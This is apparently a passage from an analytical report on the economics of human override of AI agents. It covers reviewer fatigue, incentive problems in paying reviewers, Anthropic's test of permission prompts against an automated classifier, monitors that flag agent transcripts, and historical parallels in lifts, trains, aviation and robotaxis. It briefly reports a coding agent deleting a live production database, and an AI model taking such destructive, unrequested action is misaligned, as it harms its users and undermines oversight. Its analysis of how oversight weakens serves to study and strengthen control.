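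Many of the organisations behind these surveys sell advice or software for managing AI, so they benefit when companies worry about control. Anthropic has the opposite incentive, since it benefits when customers feel comfortable letting agents run. These incentives may affect which questions each organisation asks and which answers it puts in the headline, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

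### Are they willing to pay?

None of these surveys measured what a firm would pay to keep a person able to step in. Wheeler and colleagues asked what respondents would pay to have the task automated, and the median respondent would pay $10 for a one-time service or $5 a month. They didn't offer a more expensive version with more control.

EY (2026), which advises companies on AI, reported in December that US senior leaders willingly accept higher overhead and slower rollouts to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single vendor. This is closer to willingness to pay than a wish for more oversight is, but it doesn't show how much overhead they would accept, or how much of it would pay for people. Three months earlier, EY (2026) had found that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of autonomous systems.

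Spending plans are slightly better evidence. In VentureBeat's August survey, 30 per cent of respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in AI reliability, the most common answer. But the figure was 31 per cent in July, so it barely changed while the share who expected to keep human review doubled. The fastest-growing investment may also still be a small one. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 47 per cent of companies were investing heavily in security, privacy, governance and compliance, but that category covers much more than human override.

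Claude Code's records come closest to showing what people will give up for control, because approving actions takes users' time. If a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour spends ten seconds on each of 100 permission prompts a day, approval costs her about $17 a day. Users who bypassed the prompts decided that approval wasn't worth the time it took. Those who kept approving actions may not have thought it was worth the time either, since many had just kept the default, much as most households in the Ontario study kept their original thermostat setting.

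Requiring approval could waste much more time than users spend answering prompts, because the agent sits idle until someone responds. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25 per cent more code changes. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a team that kept manual approval would lose a fifth of its potential output. The loss is probably smaller, because teams that chose auto mode may already have been more productive, and more code changes do not always mean more useful work.

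Very few firms would give up a fifth of their output to approve commands that are nearly all harmless. They might well pay for a cheaper override, such as an engineer on call who can pause several agents. A vendor could test this by offering randomly chosen customers different discounts for giving up the power to interrupt agents, and seeing how large the discount had to be before most accepted.

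### Why caution and autonomy can rise together

Companies say they are becoming more cautious, yet agents are doing more work without approval. One explanation is that companies are cautious about particular uses, while the usage figures count every action. A bank might forbid an agent to decide on loans but let it sort documents all day without review. The bank would count as cautious in KPMG's survey even if the agent took 99 per cent of its actions alone. All the technology firms in that survey were using agents by the time two-thirds had ruled out autonomous decisions in high-risk uses.

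Human review can also grow in absolute terms while it shrinks as a share of the work. Suppose a firm's agents take 1,000 actions a day and people review 200 of them. A year later the agents take 20,000 actions a day and people review 1,000. The firm now needs about five times as many reviewers, and human review could be one of its fastest-growing costs. But people now review only 5 per cent of actions, down from 20 per cent. Whether this supports the hypothesis depends on which actions people still review. If they are the ones that could do serious harm, human override still matters a great deal.

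Wider use may make firms more cautious, because they see more failures. They can respond by restricting the uses that went wrong while expanding the others. Many seem to want control that doesn't slow them down. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87 per cent of respondents said AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91 per cent of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Automated checks like auto mode are meant to offer both speed and control, which makes them a serious alternative to human approval.

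The people who ask for control over AI agents often don't have to exercise it themselves. An executive can require human approval without ever seeing a permission prompt, but a developer who sees a hundred a day has good reason to turn them off. Policies that rely on developers' patience may therefore have little effect in practice. Blake reports that 99.7 per cent of IT and security leaders told the security company Delinea that they had a formal policy on which data AI agents can access, but technical controls frequently failed to enforce it. Executives can have the software enforce their rules, for instance by locking the approval setting so that developers cannot change it. They would then find out how much slower the work becomes, and whether they still want the rule despite the delay.

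## Can people still catch errors when AI rarely fails?

Developers can answer a permission prompt without reading it, even when an executive has locked the setting that requires their approval. An override prevents harm only if someone notices when to use it, which gets harder as the system gets better.

### How supervisors lose attention and skill

Engineers who automate an industrial plant usually leave its operator to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

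The operator's attention declines first. On most shifts nothing goes wrong, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice again, and she will probably have to take over when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. She also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but there is no time for this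 in an emergency.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises the same concern about AI: people who learn a task with an agent's help may never become good enough at it to oversee the agent.

Unlike Bainbridge's operator, the supervisor of a coding agent often has too much to look at. She may see a hundred prompts a day while trying to finish her own work. But nearly all of them are harmless, so she too learns that checking seldom finds anything.

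### What it costs to keep people alert

Even a skilled reviewer may decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. As AI becomes more reliable, firms have to pay more to keep people vigilant, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online magazine. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the argument. The AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer chooses how much effort, e, to make, which costs her c(e), and she corrects a wrong answer with probability q(e). The firm can't see her effort, so it pays her R whenever the final answer is right. Her expected gain is

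**R·(1 − p + p·q(e)) − c(e)**

She will add effort until the extra pay it brings, R·p·q′(e), equals its extra cost, c′(e). The firm must double R to get the same effort from her when errors are half as common. It also has to pay R nearly every time, because nearly every answer is right anyway.

Suppose that carefully reviewing an action by the agent that updates customer accounts takes effort the reviewer values at $2 and catches 60 per cent of harmful actions, while clicking "approve" takes no effort. If one action in 500 is harmful, careful review changes the result in only 0.12 per cent of cases, so the firm would have to pay her about $1,700 per correct action to make careful review worthwhile. If one in 5,000 is harmful, it would have to pay about $17,000. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment scheme based only on accuracy can keep the required payment from growing without limit as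 harmful actions become rarer, although a better-designed one might slow the growth.

Real firms can also see how long a reviewer spends on each case, and many reviewers take pride in their work. A firm that can verify catches could pay a bounty only for verified ones. In the second case, the bounty would still have to be about $17,000, but the firm would pay it so rarely that it would average $2 an action. However, a reviewer who checked 240 actions a day would wait about seven weeks for a bounty and might lose motivation. The paradox is therefore strongest where a firm can't tell whether a reviewer is good or just lucky.

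Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways a firm might respond: it could limit or delay its use of AI, rely entirely on AI and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Only the second removes people from the work. Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* suggests why a firm might choose the third. In the model, a better algorithm can lead to worse joint results because people pay less attention.

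Yin and colleagues propose that firms plant errors in a small share of the AI's work and pay a bonus to reviewers who catch them. If a firm planted an error in one account update in 100, a bonus of about $330 would make careful review worthwhile for the reviewer, however rare real errors became. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends planted errors, to keep reviewers engaged and measure how many mistakes they catch.

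Bainbridge, however, warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about the planted errors might reduce that problem. In an experiment, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that rewards for thinking improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also raised mental load and lowered the number of tasks people completed. Planting errors also leaves real errors just as rare, so if one account update in 5,000 is harmful, an alert reviewer still prevents only 60 cents of harm for every $2 spent on review.

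### When more review catches less

Reviewers can also run out of time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each takes and C is the reviewers' available time. The account agents take 1,200 actions an hour. If each review takes two minutes, a firm would need 40 people to check every action, and one person could check only 2.5 per cent of them.

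AI companies have already far exceeded this limit with their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reporting that each week automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work and people review about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

A firm that sends too many actions to its reviewers may do worse than one that sends fewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored each action's risk, and the riskier ones went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each further review, until it reached 20 per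 cent.

| Reviews before she tires | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the simulated reviewer every action was always worse than letting some run without review. Turan says this result follows from the assumption about fatigue, which he did not fit to real people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so breaks or a second reviewer would weaken the effect. The failure rates are high because the examples were difficult and the risk score was weak.

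Turan also had a language model judge the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. If human reviewers differ as much, a firm has to decide which actions they should stop before it can measure how often they do.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

In the largest direct test of step-by-step approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with its agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage.

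Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. People refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Using the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because they caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. In the account-agent example, if review still took two minutes, lowering the catch rate from 60 to 13.6 per cent would turn a gain of $3.80 an action into a loss of 84 cents.

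Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison. The testers also risked little because they worked in a test environment, and a developer might read more carefully when a command could wipe out her own project. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises much of the research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, and both of these should have made them more likely to refuse. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54 per cent.

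The decline within sessions is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. It also doesn't report how often people and the classifier blocked safe commands, and a check that catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands is less attractive if it also blocks many safe ones.

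The software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he pointed out that auto mode would still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would have protected PocketOS.

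### What happens in real work

Anthropic compared flagged real sessions and found that serious harm the user had not explicitly requested was also more common with manual approval (6.3 per cent) than in auto mode (2.4 per cent). A model graded the harm, and "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

This comparison covers real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, harmful sessions would make up a smaller share of those flagged, and auto mode would look safer than it was. The comparison does show that manual approval often fails to stop serious harm.

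Reviewers of finished code also seem to relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten sets of code changes by AI agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth, and comments on the code fell by 22 per cent.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing, justified trust, because people who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. The agents also improved over the period, though that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because reviewers' experience predicted approval better than the date did. Even so, most of the later reviews ended without approval.

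Careful habits may not carry over from one kind of review to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands, without looking closely, as did 67 per cent of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70 against 43 per cent), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that may not be typical, but they suggest that warnings alone won't make people read approval prompts.

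However, people don't always defer to AI. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which an AI tool performed better than about three-quarters of them. Giving the radiologists access to the tool did not improve their average performance. They gave its predictions too little weight. A supervisor can therefore reduce an AI's advantage by overruling it when it is right, as well as by missing its mistakes.

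### Knowing which cases the machine handles badly

People could check far fewer actions if they knew which were most likely to be harmful. Suppose again that one account update in 5,000 is harmful, and that deletions make up 5 per cent of actions but cause 90 per cent of the harm. The payment needed to keep a reviewer alert would fall from about $17,000 per correct action to about $930, and the firm would have to pay it only for deletions. Knowledge at Wharton therefore advises firms to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

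In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) show how valuable this knowledge can be. In their model, a person decides whether to hand a case to a machine, which then acts without review. The person and the machine have different information. For instance, a shopper knows how urgently she needs an item, while her shopping agent knows how the item's price compares with the market.

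One of their examples has 16 equally likely cases. The right action in each is a number, such as the most to pay for an item, and the loss is the square of the error. The person can sort the cases into four kinds but can't tell apart the cases within a kind. In one kind the right answer is always 40, so she never gets it wrong. The machine can't distinguish the four kinds, so it is often far off when the right answer is 40, but it does much better than she does in the other three kinds.

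| Who decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The person, every time | 204 |
| The machine, every time | 202 |
| The person keeps the kind she handles better and hands over the rest | 54.5 |
| The same, but the designer optimises the machine only for the cases she hands over | 5.3 |

The person and the machine do about equally badly alone but far better together. Handling the hardest kind of case had distorted the machine's answers on the other kinds, so the last improvement comes from no longer giving it that kind. If the person couldn't tell the four kinds apart, she would have to give the machine every case or none, and her best result would be 202.

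The model assumes that she already knows who does better at each kind of case, perhaps from experience. That is reasonable for a shopping agent that often buys the wrong size, but much less reasonable for an agent that fails once in 5,000 actions, because she may never see enough failures to find a pattern. A firm could learn more by pooling failures across all its agents, or by testing them on cases it suspects are difficult.

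AI can also help choose which cases people review. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing. But people in the study made less effort when the AI seemed confident, so they are likely to miss its confident mistakes.

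An agent can also ask for help, but if it asks about everything, its user can't tell which requests matter. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to be more selective, with 65 per cent wanting a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code and 57 per cent wanting one when instructions were ambiguous.

### Which overrides keep their value?

Approving every step loses its value fastest as AI improves, because it takes the same attention however rare errors become. Approving plans should stay useful longer, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. But a plan can't show what an agent will do when something unexpected happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. At PocketOS, a reviewer could have approved a sensible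 plan to work in the test environment, and the agent might still have deleted the live database when it hit the credential problem. Plan approval therefore works best if software stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

A stop button remains useful if operators don't have to stay alert through long uneventful periods to know when to press it. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events that operators must notice quickly, though she asked who would notice when the alarm itself failed. She wanted an automatic response for faults that develop within seconds. If none was possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

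Undo requires less attention from people, since they can reverse damage they notice hours later, but it doesn't help if nobody spots a wrong figure in a customer's account until the undo window has closed.

Taking over the work by hand is the hardest override to preserve. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process themselves for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Some may welcome this. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to manual control. An accounts team could practise by processing one day's updates a month without its agent. That practice takes as much time whether the agent fails weekly or once a decade, and Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get so little experience from real faults. A firm that wants people to be able to take over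 from a very reliable agent may therefore have to spend more on training them, even though it needs them less often.

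## How long did human controls last in lifts, trains and cars?

Lift operators, train drivers and pilots all stayed at the controls after machines had taken over much of their work. Some have since gone and others remain, so their history gives some idea of how long demand for a human on hand can delay full autonomy, and what ends the delay. Cars are now going through the same change.

### Lift operators

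In the popular account, public distrust held back the automatic lift for half a century. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the driverless lift to 1900. People hated it and walked straight back out when they saw no operator. By Henn's count, the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it.

Much of that delay came from technical limits and had little to do with trust. Lee Gray, a historian of lifts, explains in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* that homeowners began installing push-button lifts in the 1890s, followed by the owners of small apartment buildings. These lifts answered one call at a time and had to run slowly to stop level with the floor. Passengers also had to open and close the doors themselves at both ends of the ride. These limits made the lifts unusable in a busy office.

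In 1925 the manufacturer Otis designed a lift that needed no operator and could collect several passengers on one trip, but it mostly went into buildings with light traffic. Another Otis design from the same year could run automatically but kept an operator, who had an emergency switch, a slow-speed switch and a handwheel for reversing. Gray takes this as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator. In a later instalment, Gray describes buildings that compromised by putting an operator on duty for the morning, noon and evening rush and letting passengers run the lift the rest of the day.

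Time's *Goods & Services* reports Otis's claim that self-service lifts became practical in busy offices only with electronic control. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* dates the modern operatorless lift to about 1953.

Owners of big new buildings then paid operators to reassure tenants in automatic lifts, which is better evidence of demand for a person. In 1954 *The New Yorker* reported that most lifts going into such buildings were automatic, but that operators would run them until the owners thought tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing". Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* includes the passage.

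People didn't pay for lift operators for long. New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 by November 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). Some of those who remained were running old lifts that nobody had replaced yet. Demand for an operator therefore seems to have delayed the operatorless office lift by about ten years. The other forty or so years of delay were mostly a wait for better lifts.

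Wages were a strong reason to stop employing lift operators. In 1927, running two lifts around the clock took four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. Otis's electronic system cost only 2.5 per cent more to install than lifts with operators. The Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, which implies that each operator cost about $6,000 a year.

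Operators could also go on strike. New York's did in September 1945, and on the fifth day thousands of people were still unable to work, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). The mayor said the strike had already cost employers and workers millions of dollars. Henn puts the lost taxes alone at $100 million, which is hard to reconcile with the mayor's figure. The override formula leaves out the risk of strikes that landlords take on when they rely on operators. The city still had 35,000 operators five years later, so the strike alone can't have eliminated the job, but it may have made landlords keener to buy automatic lifts once good ones came on the market.

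Manufacturers also tried to calm passengers. Westinghouse introduced a recorded "Phantom Voice" in 1954, and Otis followed a year later. If a passenger pressed the red emergency button, the lift stopped and the voice explained how to restart it or, in one version, how to talk to an engineer through a speaker. Henn credits the voice, the stop button and the telephone with winning the public over. That is plausible, since people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments accepted a forecasting model much more readily once they could adjust it slightly. But lifts were also improving and operators were becoming more expensive, and Henn doesn't compare buildings with and without these features.

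The button and speaker replaced only part of what an operator did. Operators had also protected passengers from one another, perhaps without anyone thinking of it as part of the job. By 1963 some women in New York would not board an empty automatic lift and waited for a group to get in first. Some newer buildings put television cameras in their lifts and had the doorman watch the screens in the lobby. At one building on East 61st Street, the doorman spotted a stranger this way, went after him and threw him out. One doorman could therefore watch every lift in the building and still step in.

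Lifts are an unusual case, so we shouldn't expect every job to go the same way. The economist James Bessen looked at 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, lift operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation (Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*). A lift is easier to run unattended than most machines because it moves along a fixed shaft and can nearly always stop safely.

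### Trains with and without staff

Driverless metros have settled on two arrangements. On London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, a computer drives the train, but an attendant on board works the doors and can drive from a control panel if the automatic system fails. On Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, trains run without staff on board. Controllers in an operations centre can stop trains and talk to passengers, and they send someone out if they can't restart a train remotely.

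Paris also put doors along the platform edge, which keep people off the track and so prevent one emergency that a driver would otherwise have to handle. The Docklands platforms have no such doors. A railway can spend money on making its track safer instead of on staff, just as a software firm can narrow an agent's permissions instead of hiring a reviewer.

The Docklands railway has kept attendants on its trains for nearly forty years, so partial autonomy need not be a brief stage before full autonomy. But the attendants also check tickets and help passengers, so their continued employment doesn't show how much the railway or its passengers would pay for their ability to drive.

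### Why airliners still have two pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial jets and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. Some are also interested in flights with a single pilot from start to finish.

Research for EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, has so far not supported having one pilot in the cockpit instead of two. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on simulator experiments, interviews, a survey and earlier studies, and concluded that in some situations one pilot could not be shown to be as safe as two.

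Much of the second pilot's value came from watching the first pilot rather than the autopilot. One simulation suggested that pilots take about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and existing sensors are less reliable at detecting this. In another experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot came back. A pilot who has been asleep can also think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and most pilots in one experiment struggled to follow a rule to wait before joining in.

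EASA concluded that flying with one pilot during the cruise can't be as safe as flying with two in current cockpits. It wants the benefits of new cockpit technology demonstrated on normal two-pilot flights first. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency now expects a decision on the rules only at the end of the decade. The ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* presents transport unions' campaign for at least two pilots throughout every flight. The unions want to protect jobs as well as passengers, but their motives don't affect the simulator results.

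The financial case is also weaker than it was for lifts. Rutten and colleagues found that most of an airline's costs would stay the same, while it would have to pay for new equipment and training. Savings might be larger if regulators let crews work longer hours, but the researchers didn't expect regulators to do so. The potential loss is far greater too, and an aircraft over the ocean can't stop and wait for help as a lift can.

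A regulator can also bring back a second person. In September 2026, the US aviation regulator withdrew permission for some Cessna Citation business jets to fly with one pilot, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Restoring the second pilot as an override is fairly easy because many people still know how to fly a Citation.

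### A car without a steering wheel

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering commercial rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation the same day.

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. Under the brake standard, brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab appears to have none. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* describes an order of 10 September in which NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information. NHTSA asked how the car meets the brake standard. It also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them, since the law forbids a manufacturer to disable required safety equipment. NHTSA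 doesn't claim in the order that Tesla did this.

Tesla maintains that the rules on manual controls do not apply to the Cybercab, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that Tesla had answered NHTSA's questions after getting an extension to 30 October, but had marked the whole file confidential. The public therefore can't tell what Tesla's legal argument is.

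The federal standards require a brake pedal but not an accelerator, as NHTSA confirmed to Cannon (2026) in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. Other standards imply that there is a driver, for example by describing turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. A company that wants to leave out a required part normally has to ask for an exemption. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, avoids needing one by adapting ordinary cars and leaving their wheels and pedals in place, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. Transport Topics reports that in 2024 General Motors gave up on its Origin, a driverless vehicle without some of the usual controls, partly because of uncertainty about the rules.

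On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out the details:

- Cars with manual controls would still need a brake pedal, and every car would have to stop within the same distance as now.
- A system on board the car would have to control the brakes. A manufacturer could not rely on commands from outside alone.
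- Brake warning lights would have to be visible from every seat, because there would be no driver to see them.

NHTSA has also proposed exceptions to the rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and tyre labels. Once all of these are final, companies may no longer need individual exemptions, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. But the old brake rule still applied when the Cybercab went into service.

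The brake rule has slowed the removal of pedals, but it is little evidence of whether people want them. It dates from 1995, when driverless cars were not a realistic prospect. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, now says that requiring manual controls in such cars "doesn't make any sense", as Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* reports.

A brake pedal could make a driverless car more dangerous. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions the risk that a passenger will press it by accident and override the driving system. Because passengers aren't watching the road, they would catch few real errors and would sometimes stop a car that was driving well. A button that makes the car pull over when it is safe would give them some control with much less risk.

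### What remote staff can do

Some human overrides remain after the steering wheel is taken out. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistance staff don't watch the cars continuously. They answer questions that a car sends when it is uncertain, and the car can accept or reject their answers. A separate team in the United States deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

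*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven companies and finds that the powers of remote staff differ. The office also released a letter in which Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, described its own arrangements. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports an exception to Waymo's rule that remote staff only give advice.

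| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice, but not drive |
| Waymo | Give advice; some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but have done so only in training |
| Tesla | Take control and drive at up to 10 mph |

All of these deployments are partly autonomous, because people are on duty to help while the vehicles run. The Cybercab has fewer manual controls than a Waymo car, but Tesla's remote staff have more power to drive than Waymo's.

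In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. Counting only the cars on the road would give fewer cars per person. Human Progress quotes a commentator who concludes from these numbers that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human help.

Waymo's staffing level doesn't show how often its cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, and Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, which allows up to 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride. If a typical question took 30 seconds to answer, the staff could have answered an average of three per ride, though they may have answered far fewer. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff help, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on people.

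Remote help is cheap. At an illustrative $30 an hour, 1.8 minutes costs about 90 cents, while a taxi driver must be paid for the whole trip and the wait for the next one. A strict staffing rule could remove most of that saving. According to the same commentator, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the rule. If Waymo had to follow that ratio for its whole fleet around the clock, it would need 1,000 people on duty, or about 25 minutes of staff time per ride.

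Remote staff can also cause mistakes. Every company told Markey's office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. A remote override can also fail if the wireless connection drops. Several companies said their vehicles are designed to reach a safe state if that happens, usually by pulling over, but this works only where there is somewhere safe to stop.

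### Riding and owning

A car that pulls over and stays there is a bigger problem for an owner than for a passenger in a fleet car. The passenger can take another car and leave the fleet operator to deal with the stopped one, while the owner has to get both herself and her car home.

Suppose a driving system fails to finish one trip in 5,000, and someone makes 1,000 trips a year for twelve years. She will be stranded 2.4 times on average. If she uses robotaxis, and each failure costs her $10 for a 20-minute wait for a replacement, her expected loss is $24. If she owns the car, and each failure costs her $400 in towing and lost time, it is $960. These figures are made up, but they show how the same failure rate can make a steering wheel almost worthless to a passenger and worth hundreds of dollars to an owner.

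At 400,000 rides a week, a fleet operator would have about 80 of these failures, enough to keep a recovery crew busy. It can also choose not to send cars where they are likely to get stuck. A private owner may have bought her car precisely to reach a cabin at the end of an unmapped track. She would need the steering wheel for trips the system refuses to start as well as those it can't finish, but it would help only if someone in the car could drive. A person who had barely driven for five years might be a poor choice to take over in heavy snow, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about plant operators, and an owner who is blind couldn't use the wheel at all.

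Labour costs also put less pressure on car owners to give up manual controls than they put on landlords. A landlord paid a lift operator every week, while a car owner pays for a steering wheel once and almost nothing to keep it. Even for a fleet, most of the saving comes from removing the driver. Waymo has already done this while keeping the steering wheels, so removing them would only save the cost of the parts and prevent passengers from interfering.

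Carmakers' plans are only weak evidence of what owners want. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in 2025 that the company would fit the Cybercab with a wheel and pedals if necessary, and photographers later spotted test prototypes with both. But she was talking about regulation, and test cars often have controls that customers never get. A Carscoops journalist suggests that Tesla should build one version without controls for fleets and another with them for private buyers who sometimes want to drive, which seems sensible but is only an opinion. The rides in Austin don't show what owners want either, since a passenger who accepts a car without a wheel for fifteen minutes may still refuse to buy one.

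A carmaker could measure how much buyers value manual controls by selling the same model with and without them and varying the price difference between regions. It would have to separate people who want the wheel for emergencies from those who enjoy driving, perhaps by guaranteeing some buyers rescue within an hour if the car gets stuck. If most of those buyers would then no longer pay extra for the wheel, they had mainly wanted it to avoid being stranded.

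A firm that buys finished work produced by AI, such as translated documents, is like a passenger, because it can reject a bad result and go to another supplier. A firm that runs an AI agent inside its own systems is more like an owner. PocketOS could have switched to a different coding agent within minutes, but it would still have had to recover its database.

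## Who would supply override, and who would pay for it?

A firm that runs AI agents inside its own systems can rarely provide a full override on its own. It may need a pause button from the vendor, a cloud host that allows a limited time to undo changes, and someone on call overnight. Suppliers can include these in every product, reserve them for more expensive business plans, sell them as a separate monitoring service, or hire out people who step in for many customers.

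### What vendors include and what they charge for

Vendors tend to include the ability to stop an agent and charge extra for help in knowing when to stop it. Microsoft (2026) lets any firm that subscribes to its cloud services approve, block or delete AI agents at no extra cost. The paid version of Agent 365, its software for managing agents, also limits the tools agents can use and detects and blocks threats. It went on general sale on 1 May 2026 and covers both Microsoft's agents and other companies', according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Agent 365 Goes Live as Company Unveils E7 Suite* (2026).

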